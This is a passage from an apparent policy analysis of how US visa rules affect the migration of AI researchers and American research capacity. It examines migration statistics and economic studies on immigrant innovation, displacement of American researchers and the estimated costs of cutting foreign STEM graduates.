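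These applicants can finish the process inside the United States. People abroad need an appointment at a consulate, and the State Department suspended all immigrant visa appointments on August 26, 2026, according to *All visa appointments canceled until further notice* (Giaritelli, 2026). A researcher already working on an O-1A was less exposed to that disruption than one waiting overseas.

### When repeated renewal is good enough

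The O-1A can cover the French researcher until she gets a green card. If USCIS approves an EB-1A or a waiver in her first year, the green card should arrive before the O-1A needs renewing. The low EB-1A approval rate is a smaller problem for her because she can use the waiver instead, though she would wait about a year longer.

Whether a researcher born in China or India can stay for good depends mainly on getting into the EB-1 queue. A wait of four to six years means one to three one-year renewals after the first three years. If USCIS refused 12 percent of extensions, the chance of getting through three renewals without a refusal would be 68 percent, and an employer could often correct a weak petition and file again. That is an acceptable risk for someone at a stable company who keeps publishing, but a poor one for a founder whose startup may run out of money, particularly if DHS ends the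 grace period.

A researcher born in India who qualifies only for the waiver cannot count on O-1A renewals. A 28-year wait would require 25 one-year extensions. If USCIS refused 2 percent of extension requests, her chance of avoiding a refusal would be about 60 percent. At a 12 percent refusal rate, it would be 4 percent. She would also have to remain at the top of her field, by USCIS's standard, for most of her career. The H-1B is safer if she can get one, since she would not have to keep proving extraordinary ability. It would also allow her husband to work.

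## Where researchers go when a route closes

USCIS counts petitions but doesn't track what happens to the people named in them, so the evidence on where researchers go comes from online career profiles, hand-checked samples of scientists and a federal survey of people with doctorates. It suggests that fewer AI researchers are moving to the United States than in 2022, and that most of those already there have stayed. The evidence on how visas affected these trends is much weaker, because most of the data end before the September 2025 proclamation or within months after it.

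### The 89 percent fall

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017 and 80 percent in the last year. This is the most quoted figure on the decline.

Stanford got the data from the company Zeki, which has identified 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to AI research, datasets or models. The data cover 21 countries, with about 220,500 of the people in the United States. Only 42 percent of the US group have a PhD, so it is much broader than the doctoral graduates who might try for an O-1A. Zeki builds each person's career history from public sources, assigns them each year to the country where they worked, and records a move when the location of their job changes.

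Under the same claim on its web page, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) charts net flow (arrivals minus departures), although the claim's wording suggests a count of arrivals. Net flow into the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and had fallen to 26.0 by 2025. These are 12-month averages, and the published values for every country are multiples of one-twelfth, so they are almost certainly people per month. If so, the United States gained about 3,900 AI researchers and developers in 2022 and 312 in 2025.

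If the 89 and 80 percent figures also apply to net flow, the monthly gain was about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024. The gain therefore rose for several years after 2017, and all of the decline has come since 2022.

The net gain in researchers can fall much more sharply than arrivals do. Suppose 500 researchers arrive each month and 370 leave, for a net gain of 130. If arrivals then fall about 10 percent, to 448, and departures rise to 422, the net gain falls 80 percent, to 26. Stanford does not publish arrivals and departures separately, so the true split is unknown.

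Some outlets have misreported the 80 percent figure. Fortune (2026) described the decline as "accelerating 80% in the past year alone", which would mean that the rate of decline had increased by 80 percent. Appalach-AI's *AI Researchers Are Leaving the U.S.* says that 80 percent of the drop since 2017 happened in the last year. By the implied figures, the last year accounts for about half of the drop, or 104 of the 210 people a month. Fortune did report that more researchers were still arriving than leaving, which the phrase "brain drain" tends to hide.

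Late updates to profiles may have exaggerated the most recent fall. According to Stanford HAI's methods appendix, people often wait months before adding a new job, and Zeki keeps them at their last known location until they do. The missing moves lower the counts of both arrivals and departures, which pulls net flow toward zero. Averaging over 12 months smooths the line but does not correct the undercount.

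Delays in updating profiles can't explain the whole decline, though. An earlier Zeki chart, described in Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025), already showed net flow falling from late 2022, and people who moved in 2023 have had plenty of time to update their profiles.

The gap in coverage of China is more serious. A researcher who leaves a California laboratory for Beijing may drop out of Zeki's data instead of counting as a departure. It is also unclear how well the data cover people arriving from China, one of the largest sources of AI researchers in America.

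ThePrint reported that India had the largest net outflow of any country, at 16.9, but that is only about 200 people a year from a group of 50,460. India's outflow had been far larger, and it shrank at about the same time as America's gain did. The smaller net figure could reflect either fewer Indians leaving for the United States or more coming back.

### Other counts show a smaller fall

In a separate chapter, Stanford HAI publishes another measure, based on LinkedIn data. LinkedIn counts members as AI talent if they list at least two AI engineering skills or have held an AI job, and it records a move when they change the location on their profile. In 2025 the United States had a net gain of 1.2 AI workers for every 10,000 LinkedIn members. About 88 of every 10,000 American members count as AI talent, so the gain was roughly 1.4 percent of the AI workforce. Zeki's 312 people are 0.14 percent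 of its American group, about a tenth of that rate.

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) counts arrivals instead of net flow. Worldwide, 315,000 people with AI skills moved to another country in 2025, 12 percent fewer than in 2024, according to BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026). The United States was still the most popular destination but lost some of its share, according to an accompanying BCG article. Arrivals of AI talent in the United States must therefore have fallen by more than 12 percent.

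BCG's definition is very loose, since one skill, such as data science, is enough to qualify. Its figures for PhD holders in all fields are a useful check. Their moves fell 19 percent worldwide, but the share going to the United States rose, so the number moving there fell by less than 19 percent, if it fell at all.

Arrivals of AI researchers have probably fallen by much less than 80 percent. Published AI researchers may have stopped coming while data scientists and biologists with doctorates have not, but a steep drop in a net figure, for a year when many moves do not yet appear on profiles, is weak evidence of that.

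### Most of those already there have stayed

The clearest evidence on departures covers only 100 people. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) follows up a 2020 study of 675 researchers who wrote 175 papers, drawn at random from the 1,428 accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2019. The 100 are those who had a first degree from a Chinese university and were studying or working at American institutions in 2019.

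Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace looked up where the same 100 people worked in 2025. They found 87 still at American institutions, ten at Chinese companies or universities, and three elsewhere. Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdocs.

Thirteen departures in six years is a little over 2 percent a year. With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed could plausibly be from 79 to 92 percent. Employers were classified partly by where they are headquartered, so someone at an American company's laboratory in Beijing could count as having stayed. Even so, the result rules out a mass return to China among this group.

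These researchers had a paper at a top conference by 2019. Many could now plausibly qualify for an O-1A or a green card based on their record, and some had probably settled their immigration status years ago. Their staying is weak evidence of whether a new graduate with one paper and two more chances in the H-1B lottery would stay.

A federal survey covers ordinary graduates better. NCSES (2025) found that 32,650 of the 44,450 temporary visa holders who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were living in the United States in 2023. The table adds rates for other groups from two more sets of NCSES figures, including *Temporary visa holders receiving S&E doctorates in 2015–17 and 2010–12* (2024).

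| Foreign doctorate holders | Graduated | Still in the US |
|---|---|---|
| All science and engineering | 2017–19 | 73% in 2023 |
| From Asia | 2017–19 | 77% in 2023 |
| From Europe | 2017–19 | 63% in 2023 |
| Computing and mathematics | 2015–17 | 79% in 2021 |
| Computing and mathematics | 2010–12 | 63% in 2021 |
| All science and engineering | 2010–12 | 65% in 2021 |

Computing and mathematics graduates are more likely than average to still be in the US after five years, but slightly less likely after ten. The two rates come from different graduating classes, and the earlier class, measured at ten years, may have had a lower rate all along. Or perhaps these graduates leave later than other scientists. Someone without a green card case would use up three years of OPT and six on an H-1B by the end of the ninth year.

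None of these graduates faced the 2025 and 2026 restrictions when looking for their first jobs. Those who finished in 2019 could use OPT for an ordinary filing fee and enter an H-1B lottery in which wages did not affect the odds. It will be several years before the survey covers the first classes to graduate under the new rules.

Data on new graduates' plans are available sooner. In 2017, 74.3 percent of new PhDs on temporary visas intended to stay in the country, compared with 76.2 percent in 2023, according to NCSES's *Intention to stay in the U.S. after doctorate receipt* (2024). Students from Africa accounted for some of the overall increase, as the share of them intending to stay rose from 71 to 86 percent. There was no sign before 2024 that foreign students were losing interest in American careers.

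### How arrivals can fall while researchers stay

Retention can be high while arrivals fall because stay rates count only people who came to the US. These rates leave out someone who would have applied to Carnegie Mellon but enrolled at Tsinghua or Munich instead.

A hypothetical country has 10,000 foreign AI researchers, of whom 3 percent leave each year. If 800 arrive in a year, it gains 500. If only 350 arrive, the gain falls by 90 percent, to 50, even though 97 percent of its researchers still stay and the total keeps growing. After ten years at the lower rate, the country has about 10,400 foreign researchers, compared with 14,400 if arrivals had stayed at 800. The shortfall is hard to notice at first because laboratories lose no more people than before.

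The NeurIPS data partly fit this pattern. In 2019, 56 percent of authors with a first degree from China were at American institutions and 37 percent were at Chinese ones. Between 2019 and 2022, authors of Chinese origin rose from 29 percent of all authors to nearly half, and the share of all authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that more of China's best researchers are staying in China from the start.

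The number of top Chinese researchers working abroad may hardly have changed between 2019 and 2022, because China was producing many more of them and keeping most of the increase. In 2019, about 18 of every 100 NeurIPS authors were Chinese researchers working outside China. In 2022, the figure was about 20 in 100, assuming everyone at a Chinese institution that year was of Chinese origin.

*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), from the Berlin technology think tank Interface, reports that arrivals of Indian students in the United States fell 46 percent in a year and arrivals of Chinese students fell 26 percent. These figures cover all subjects and levels of study, and master's students may have reacted more strongly than funded PhD students. A similar fall among future machine-learning PhDs would reduce the number of people who could ever apply for an O-1A without changing stay rates.

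### Germany, the Netherlands and the rest of Europe

Interface compared two snapshots of online profiles, from April 2024 and September 2025, and sorted 1.6 million people by how closely they work with AI. It found more than 17,000 AI researchers and engineers in Germany, 65 percent more than in April 2024. The number rose 87 percent in the Netherlands and 117 percent in Italy, and fell 45 percent in France, according to Science|Business, a news service that covers European research.

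Some of these changes are implausibly large. France is unlikely to have lost nearly half its AI researchers in 17 months, even though it issued 7.9 percent fewer long-term talent visas in 2025 and its companies were hiring less. Interface used a language model to identify researchers from their profiles, and the model was right about 80 percent of the time in a test on 100 profiles. Small changes in how people describe their jobs could therefore move thousands of them between categories. Science|Business also cautions that the method may explain part of the swings.

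Migrants also do not account for most of Germany's increase. The share of its AI workforce with a German first degree rose from 46 to 49.8 percent. If the same shares apply to researchers and engineers, Germany added about 6,700 of them, of whom 3,700 had German first degrees. The other 3,000 had first degrees from other countries, and some had been living in Germany for years before taking an AI job.

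More AI workers now move from the United States to Europe than the other way, and this is the finding with the most bearing on American policy. Interface found this in its latest data, for the first time in the period it covers. Revelio Labs, which supplied Interface's data, found the same reversal among all technology workers. The margin was very small, and movement had slowed in both directions. Europe had a net gain because moves to the United States fell steeply, so the gain consists largely of people who stayed in Europe.

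Among European countries, the Netherlands has seen the sharpest rise in technology workers arriving from the United States. It also retains international graduates at about twice the European average rate. France was still the largest net destination for American technology workers, despite its losses elsewhere.

BCG's *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* (2025) found that more countries had lost share of mobile AI talent than had gained it. Germany's share had slipped slightly by August 2025, which seems to conflict with the 65 percent growth Interface reported. Both use data from Revelio Labs (for BCG, according to Center for Global Development's *Global Talent Mobility in 2025*), so the disagreement comes from their definitions, not the underlying profiles. A country's share of international movers can also fall while its AI workforce grows from its own universities.

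Canada, the obvious alternative for someone already in North America, does not seem to have benefited. It fell from the top three destinations for skilled workers to seventh in BCG's data, and according to Zeki, it lost a net 85 AI researchers and developers in 2025.

### Going home to India and China

India now ranks among the top three destinations for AI talent, according to BCG. Most arrivals come from the United States, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Canada, which suggests that they are mostly Indians going home. BCG cannot say why they moved. Presumably some lost their immigration status and others had offers from one of the 880 or more technology centers that multinational companies run in Bengaluru.

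Returns to China are harder to count because neither Interface nor Zeki has proper data on the country. The share of the American AI workforce with a Chinese first degree fell from 10.6 to 7.7 percent between Interface's two snapshots, which Interface takes as a sign that Chinese efforts to bring scientists home are working. But the share would fall by the same amount if no Chinese researcher left and the whole workforce grew by 38 percent. The share with an Indian degree rose from 15.6 to 19.0 percent over the same months, so other groups were growing faster.

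The ten returnees in the Carnegie sample were an unusually successful group. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, in 2023. Such cases get a lot of attention because of these later careers, but ten people are too few to show whether the best researchers are the most likely to leave.

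Interface also cites a 75 percent rise in departures by scientists of Chinese descent after 2018, when the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. That rise could still involve few people. If 2 percent had been leaving each year, it would bring the rate to 3.5 percent, and a survey would still show that nearly everyone had stayed.

### What other countries offer

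Several governments have tried to attract researchers whom the United States might lose. The European Union has a program called Choose Europe for Science. Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland offer incentives such as tax breaks and language training to skilled workers from outside Europe. In January 2026, the European Union and India concluded a trade agreement with a companion framework on migration. Once the deal takes effect, it will give Indian professionals legal routes into 17 service sectors, including IT and research.

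France is the only country for which Interface reports how many people used such visas. In 2025 it issued 15.9 percent fewer visas to salaried workers, even though it had relaxed a tax on employers who hire from outside the European Union. Visas for people with special skills and talents, including scientists, rose by only 1.4 percent. So making it cheaper to hire foreigners did little while companies were hiring fewer people.

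Germany may be attracting future researchers while they are still students. Its enrollment of Indian students rose by nearly 20 percent, and Interface suggests that some of them would previously have gone to the United States. If they study machine learning and then work in Germany, US figures will not count them as people who lost a visa.

### How much visas explain

The timing of the decline in Zeki's data suggests that tighter visa rules did not cause all of it. Net flow peaked in 2022. In January of that year, the government had clarified the O-1A and added fields to the STEM OPT extension, so these routes were getting easier when net flow began to fall. The $100,000 payment came almost three years later. The proposed H-1B and OPT fees and the new limits on internships date from 2026, after the data end.

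Zeki attributes the decline to cuts to federal science funding, less hiring by large companies and other countries' efforts to build their own AI industries. The funding cuts came in February 2025, after the decline had begun, so they could only have made it steeper. Weaker hiring fits the timing better, since technology companies began laying people off after the pandemic. But demand for AI skills had recovered strongly by 2025. These skills appeared in 13.2 percent of job postings in the US information sector, up from 7.8 percent a year earlier, according to Stanford HAI. Weak hiring is therefore a poor explanation for the latest and steepest part of the decline, unless hiring for research jobs followed a different trend.

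Pay and resources help explain why people come to the United States, but not why fewer have been coming. The median software salary is about $131,000 in the United States and $12,000 in the Indian state of Karnataka, which includes Bengaluru. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Fortune, 23 times the Chinese figure. These attractions did not disappear between 2024 and 2025, so if arrivals really fell sharply then, something else must have outweighed them.

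BCG, by contrast, concludes that pay and opportunity still matter more than policy, because its figures show the United States gaining share among skilled workers in general while tightening its immigration rules. But BCG's earlier edition attributed the worldwide slowdown partly to tighter rules in Canada and Britain. If those rules turned people away, immigration policy does affect where they go, and the United States may have gained share because its competitors tightened their rules faster.

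Comparing nationalities gives a rough test of how much green card queues matter. Indians and Chinese are among the most likely to stay, even though they wait far longer than anyone else. In 2017, 83 percent of each group were still in the United States five years after their doctorates, compared with 57 percent of South Koreans and 71 percent of Europeans, according to the National Science Board's *Five-year stay rates of foreign students on temporary visas receiving S&E doctorates* (2019). Conditions at home are a more likely reason for the difference, since a Korean or German engineer can return to a rich country with established research employers.

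Green card queues may still reduce stay rates, even given this comparison. If Indians could get green cards as quickly as Koreans, 90 percent might stay, as in 2003. The Chinese rate was 93 percent that year. Most of its decline came before 2013, when the gap between research opportunities in the US and China was already closing, and the rate has barely changed since. Chinese graduates from the class of 2017 to 2019 lived through the China Initiative, the pandemic travel bans and proposals to exclude Chinese students, and 83 percent of them were still in the US in 2023.

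Hostility may deter newcomers more than it drives out residents. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing Chinese students' visas from 2018 onward, and researchers told them that border officers had searched and confiscated their devices. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42 percent felt racially profiled by the government. A professor with a house and children at school may put up with this, but a 22-year-old choosing between Beijing and Boston has less reason to, particularly now that she can work on leading models in either city.

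Interviews for the Interface report produced similar findings. Catherine Schneider told Science|Business that she had spoken to technology workers who were asking for transfers to European offices because American immigration rules were changing so fast. Others mentioned quality of life, or safety for people of different identities. Her coauthor Siddhi Pal said that people can change their plans before a policy takes effect. That is plausible, and it would mean that a proposed fee could deter students even if DHS never collects it. But a few interviews can't establish how common each motive is.

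In *China Welcomes STEM Talent While the United States Pushes It Away* (2025), ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, argues more confidently that tighter visas push Chinese graduates home and high H-1B fees deter companies from hiring Indians. Chinese and Indian students earned 52 percent of the STEM doctorates that went to temporary visa holders in 2023, so the losses could be large if ITIF is right. The first H-1B charge did change what employers filed, since petitions for workers abroad fell by 91 percent while it applied. But the drop in petitions doesn't show whether those workers took jobs in another country, stayed home or came on a different visa.

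The H-1B lottery offers a better way to isolate the effect of a visa. Until 2026 USCIS drew registrations at random, so only luck should have separated winners from losers with the same employer and degree. If, for example, 80 percent of winners and 60 percent of losers were in the United States five years later, the effect of winning would be 20 percentage points. Pay, politics and family ties would affect both groups equally, so they could not explain the difference. Since March 2026 the draws have been weighted by wage, so researchers would have to compare people within each wage level.

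Career profiles cannot show whether losing the H-1B lottery made a researcher leave the US, because they list employers and cities but not visa status. A researcher who lost three draws and moved to Amsterdam looks the same as one who moved there for a better job. USCIS has records of who lost, and tax records could show who was still earning a salary in the US afterward. Linking the two would also show how many of those who lost stayed by another route, including the O-1A.

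## What happens to research capacity

When the United States loses a researcher, it loses her work and whatever she would have added to her colleagues' work. Economists mostly find that skilled immigrants raise American research output, although a well-known study of mathematics found that newcomers displaced Americans. The effect of a visa restriction on research also depends on whether the researcher would produce as much elsewhere and whether someone else would take her place. An O-1A route open only to proven researchers would keep many established scientists but lose students who might have reached that level later.

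### Whether the same person produces more in the United States

If a machine-learning researcher would do equally good work in Toronto and Pittsburgh, closing a visa route moves research to another country without reducing it. O'Brien cites a study that found immigrant scientists in the United States were "far more productive" than those who migrated to other countries. Part of that gap probably reflects differences in ability between the two groups. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration* (Kermani and McQuade, 2025) reports that people who move abroad have more ability on average than those who stay home, and that this is especially true of people who move to the United States. A scientist good enough for a job at Stanford might also have outperformed her colleagues in Toronto.

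The earnings of people who went home offer a fairer comparison. Kermani, McQuade and a third economist matched workers who had returned from the United States with people who had never left. Before one of them moved, the two people in each pair had worked in the same country for the same employer, in the same position and at similar pay. Returnees to emerging economies earned about 8 percent more than their matches, or 13 percent more if they had spent at least five years in America. People who went home after large layoffs at their American employer also earned more, so the gain does not just reflect successful people choosing to return.

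People therefore seem to learn something useful in American jobs. But the sample covers all kinds of college-educated workers, and pay is only a rough measure of research productivity. The pay data also reflect what people can do after leaving, and don't measure how much more they produced while they had American colleagues and equipment.

### What immigrants add to other people's work

*The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States* (Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues, 2024) attributes 32 percent of American innovation since 1990 to immigrants. O'Brien and Neufeld both use this estimate to argue against visa restrictions. The paper measures innovation by patents, and more than half of the 32 percent it credits to immigrants comes from patents by US-born inventors.

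The economists used Social Security numbers to find out which inventors were immigrants. The first five digits show roughly when the government issued the number. People born in the United States normally get one in childhood, so an inventor who got one at 20 or later is probably an immigrant. By this method, immigrants were 16 percent of inventors between 1990 and 2016 but produced 23 percent of patents. Their share was above 25 percent in computers and communications.

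Bernstein and colleagues compared the former co-inventors of 9,405 inventors who died at 60 or younger with the co-inventors of similar inventors who had not died. Co-inventors' patenting fell by about 16 percent after an immigrant inventor died, compared with 9 percent after a US-born inventor died. Because the co-inventors did not choose when these deaths happened, the drops are good evidence that the inventors who died had been making them more productive. The gap remained after the economists adjusted for age, past patents and number of collaborators.

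The last step is a formula for an inventor's productivity:

productivity = A × (1 + N)^b × (1 + M)^c

A is the inventor's own ability, and N and M are the numbers of US-born people and immigrants she has patented with. The exponents b and c, which the economists estimated from the deaths, measure how much each kind of collaborator helps. To calculate what one group would produce without the other, the economists remove the other group from the formula. They then divide American innovation into four parts, calculating the last two by subtraction.

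| Source of innovation | Share of total | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| US-born inventors, without help from immigrants | 60% | US-born |
| Immigrants, without help from US-born inventors | 15% | Immigrants |
| Extra output of US-born inventors from working with immigrants | 17% | Immigrants |
| Extra output of immigrants from working with US-born inventors | 8% | US-born |

Immigrants get credit for 32 percent (15 plus 17), but the formula implies a loss of 40 percent if they had never come, because the 8 percent in the last row would disappear too.

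But the 40 percent figure holds only if nobody would have replaced them, which is unrealistic. An American engineer who never met her Indian co-inventor would probably have worked with someone else. A death also interrupts a team's existing projects, which doesn't happen when a scientist never gets a visa. In an earlier draft, which put the immigrant share at 36 percent, Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that they could not estimate the total effect of changing the number of immigrant inventors.

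*Immigration, Innovation, and Growth* (Terry, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method and reaches a much smaller number, estimating that the increase in immigration since 1965 may have raised American innovation and wages by 5 percent. The estimate covers immigrants in general, not just inventors, and comes from a model of how migration and economic growth affect each other. The two results measure different things, but the gap between them is a reason not to read 32 percent as the amount at stake in visa policy.

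AI researchers may differ from inventors in general. Much of their work appears in papers and code, or stays confidential, so patent data don't capture it. The data also end in 2016, before AI systems could do any of a research team's work. The finding that losing a collaborator makes people less productive probably still holds in AI, where large teams build most of the leading systems.

### When newcomers displace Americans

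Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* provides the strongest evidence of displacement. Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades and specialized in different subjects from Americans. For every American paper in the same field, they published 1.4 on integral equations but only 0.06 in statistics. Many emigrated after 1992. More than 1,000 left, about 30 percent of them for the United States, according to a 2012 summary by NBER, an economic research organization. As a result, competition suddenly increased in some American specialties but hardly changed in others.

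Americans in the specialties closest to the émigrés' became less productive. They wrote fewer outstanding papers, and more of them moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' own students did better than other students at the same universities, but students of American advisers in the affected fields lost more than the émigrés' students gained. The émigrés' papers roughly offset the drop in Americans' papers, so total US output hardly changed.

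Borjas and Doran's explanation is that research depends on scarce resources, such as university posts and readers' attention. A new colleague brings useful ideas but also competes for those resources. In AI, computing power could be another. If a laboratory's researchers share a fixed number of chips, each new researcher leaves fewer for the others. When one leaves, the others can use her share, so the laboratory's output falls by less than she contributed.

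This evidence supports restriction better than wage comparisons do. It suggests that if fewer foreigners came, Americans in the same specialties could get better posts and do much of the research the foreigners would have done. But that depends heavily on the supply of jobs. Mathematicians in the 1990s competed for a limited number of faculty posts, whereas AI companies have been hiring quickly and can add positions when they find good people. Displacement is therefore more likely among AI professors than among researchers at companies.

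Visa lotteries provide another test, because chance decides which employers get workers. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found companies that won H-1B lotteries were no more innovative than those that lost. This seriously challenges the idea that every lost H-1B reduces the country's research. The study is weaker evidence about AI, since many H-1B workers do routine programming and an average across them can hide large gains from a few scientists. Clemens and colleagues cite a 2022 lottery study that linked H-1B hires to greater success among startups.

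Foreign students can also displace Americans in university admissions, but a research review by Clemens and colleagues found no sign that they reduce the number of Americans studying at universities nationally. Clemens told The PIE News that for every ten foreign students who stay away, there are eight fewer places for Americans, because foreign students' tuition pays for teaching and facilities that Americans also use.

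This argument is much weaker for AI doctorates. Universities usually pay PhD students instead of charging them tuition, so losing one doesn't reduce revenue the way losing a tuition-paying student does. The few studies that found displacement looked at the most selective research universities, where places are limited and many leading AI researchers train. If foreign applicants stopped coming, some Americans would probably get into better PhD programs. Whether they would do equally good research depends on how strong the next applicants are.

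### When the work moves abroad

Some of the research lost to visa limits continues in other countries. The economist Agostina Brinatti found that after the first Trump administration tightened H-1B policy in 2017, many computer scientists who would have come to the United States joined Canadian companies instead. Canada's technology sector and exports grew. According to a Hoover Institution overview of her work and other studies, American computer scientists' wages rose modestly, but employment in the wider economy fell, partly because American companies faced stronger Canadian competition.

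The same overview describes an earlier and larger case from the technology boom of the 1990s, when many Indians studied computer science in the hope of working in America. The H-1B cap kept thousands of them at home, where they helped build an industry whose IT exports overtook those of the United States in the mid-2000s. Gaurav Khanna, who studied this period, also found that the Indians who did reach America increased innovation there. The cap therefore deprived the United States of the work that those it kept out would have done there, and led to more competition from India.

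In the Canadian case, the workers joined other countries' companies. But when an American AI company employs a scientist at its London office, the company keeps her research, and the United States mainly loses her effect on the people around her. Her output counts as lost in American statistics only if they are compiled by location rather than by company.

Opening an office abroad makes sense for a company with hundreds of researchers, but a ten-person startup can rarely justify it for one hire. The startup will probably hire someone else or leave the position unfilled.

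### Which employers lose most

Large AI companies are the best protected, since they can pay an H-1B fee, prepare a strong O-1A petition or employ the researcher overseas. A fall in student numbers would affect them later, when smaller doctoral classes reached the job market.

Universities would be affected sooner. Doctoral students do much of a laboratory's daily research, and the proposed OPT fees would add a direct cost. O'Brien explains that DHS would charge the fees to the university that recommends the student, not to the student or the employer. A university with 100 STEM graduates who each used all three years of OPT would owe $10 million. It might ask students or employers to cover the cost, limit its recommendations, or admit fewer foreign students.

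Startups lose both employees and founders when visas are restricted. About 30 percent of the average startup's workers are migrants, according to Kermani and McQuade. Neufeld reports that 7 percent of foreign-born PhDs do research and development at startups, compared with 16 percent of those born in the United States. New restrictions would make it even harder for startups to hire foreign-born PhDs.

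The effect on startup founding is harder to measure but may be large. According to the Hoover Institution, Giovanni Peri estimates that the roughly 500,000 international graduate students in the United States are associated with about 4,000 additional startups a year. If the relationship is proportional, a one-third fall in students would mean about 1,300 fewer startups a year. Clemens and colleagues report that US-born founders account for about a third of the extra startups linked to foreign master's students, so the loss would include some companies that Americans would have started.

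Immigrant and US-born founders seem to benefit from working together. Three years after founding, startups with both have 23 percent more employees than those with only US-born founders. Because the best entrepreneurs may seek out mixed teams, Kermani, McQuade and a colleague also estimated the effect using year-to-year changes in the share of foreign students on founders' degree courses, which affect whom a founder happens to meet. This method gave a larger advantage of 44 percent. An American student in a machine-learning program with no foreign classmates may therefore miss meeting a future business partner.

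Early-career hiring could become harder for all employers. Amy Nice, a lawyer at the Institute for Progress, wrote for the Hoover Institution that the Labor Department was expected to finalize a sharp increase in the wages it requires for H-1B and green card sponsorship. She warned it could price new graduates out of many jobs, including at nonprofits. Large AI laboratories already pay far more than most of these minimums, but universities and small research institutes often cannot afford to.

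### The estimate of a one-third cut

In *Brain Freeze*, the most widely cited forecast of the damage, Clemens, Neufeld and Nice estimate that the economy would be $240 billion to $481 billion a year smaller after a decade if a third fewer foreign STEM graduates entered the workforce each year. In September 2025, Clemens and colleagues described the one-third cut as an informative scenario, not a prediction. By April 2026, they called it a conservative estimate of the combined effect of ending OPT, limiting students to four-year stays and giving senior workers priority for H-1Bs. Nice now writes that new policies will reduce the pipeline by "at least a third".

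The government has since adopted versions of the last two policies. It has proposed high fees for OPT instead of abolishing it, though O'Brien expects them to "essentially destroy" the program.

The one-third figure rests partly on a survey of 611 prospective students. The share likely to enroll in the United States fell from 67 percent to 57 percent if students could no longer count on staying until they finished, and to 48 percent if OPT ended. Going from 67 to 48 percent means 28 percent fewer enrollments, so ending OPT alone would come close to a one-third cut. But the respondents came through student recruitment companies and were not a random sample, and people may react less strongly to a real policy than to a survey question.

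Actual numbers have also fallen. New international enrollment fell 17 percent in fall 2025, according to Neufeld, and Nice reports that visas for new students have fallen by about a third since the restrictions began. These figures cover all subjects and degrees, so they may overstate the fall among funded doctoral students.

Foreign-born graduates of American universities make up 18.7 percent of the country's STEM workers with degrees, so removing a third of them reduces that workforce by 6.2 percent. They make up 34.6 percent of STEM workers with PhDs, so removing a third reduces that group by 11.5 percent. STEM workers with degrees are 4.7 percent of the American labor force, so the 6.2 percent reduction equals 0.29 percent of the labor force.

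Clemens and colleagues then apply an earlier study of American cities, in which Peri and two coauthors found that raising foreign STEM workers' share of the labor force by one percentage point adds 0.27 to 0.54 points to annual productivity growth. A 0.29-point loss in that share therefore lowers growth by 0.08 to 0.16 points a year. After ten years, the economy is 0.8 to 1.6 percent smaller than it would otherwise be, or $240 billion to $481 billion based on its 2025 size of $30.4 trillion.

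Each step of the estimate is a multiplication, so halving the cut halves the estimated loss. Timing matters even more, because the estimate of $240 billion to $481 billion assumes that the workforce is already 6.2 percent smaller in the first of the ten years. A cut in new graduates takes decades to have its full effect on the workforce, since most workers have already graduated. If the shortfall grew steadily and reached its full size after 20 years, the ten-year loss would be a quarter as large.

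| Lasting cut in foreign STEM graduates | Fewer STEM workers | Fewer STEM workers with PhDs | Yearly loss after ten years, full shortfall from the start | Yearly loss after ten years, shortfall building over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 1.9% | 3.5% | $72 to $145 billion | $18 to $36 billion |
| One-third | 6.2% | 11.5% | $240 to $481 billion | $60 to $120 billion |
| One-half | 9.3% | 17.3% | $360 to $722 billion | $90 to $180 billion |

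A loss of $60 billion to $120 billion a year is still large, and it would keep growing in the second decade. The link to productivity is less certain than the head count because it comes from comparing cities between 1990 and 2010. A city can gain partly by attracting companies from other cities, which doesn't benefit the country as a whole.

The estimate also assumes that other workers don't fill the gap. Clemens and colleagues defend this by pointing to what happened after the government extended OPT for STEM graduates in 2008. By 2019, six times as many of these graduates were working on OPT, yet arrivals of H-1B workers from abroad had not fallen systematically. If an increase in American-trained graduates did not reduce arrivals of workers trained abroad, a decrease might not raise them.

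This is reassuring about the past, but the H-1B now has more applicants than places. When a graduate of an American university drops out of the lottery, someone else gets the place. Clemens and colleagues accept that this would reduce the number of workers lost, but argue that the replacements would be less productive on average. The replacement could be a very poor match for AI research, since a place that would have gone to a machine-learning PhD might go to an experienced database administrator.

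They also reach a one-third cut in a second scenario, in which just as many students enroll but OPT ends. Of every 100 foreign STEM graduates, about 48 now get a work visa, 34 of them after OPT and 14 without it. If half of those 34 could still find a sponsor, the total would drop to 31, a fall of 35 percent. The fall would be 18 percent if three-quarters could, and 53 percent if a quarter could. Nobody knows which share is closest, because employers have never had to do without OPT.

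PhDs depend less than other graduates on the sequence of OPT, H-1B and green card. By the same method, ending OPT would cut the number of PhDs moving from a student visa to a work visa by about 36 percent. But 60 to 65 percent of foreign STEM PhDs are still in the country eight years after graduating, and fewer than half of them stayed through that sequence. Others married Americans, or left briefly and came back on a new visa. If as many people could still use those alternatives, ending OPT would reduce the number of PhDs who stay long term by about a sixth, about half the drop in visa transitions. The loss would be larger if OPT also helped some of the people who now stay by other means, as it may have.

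### What the country loses and what the world loses

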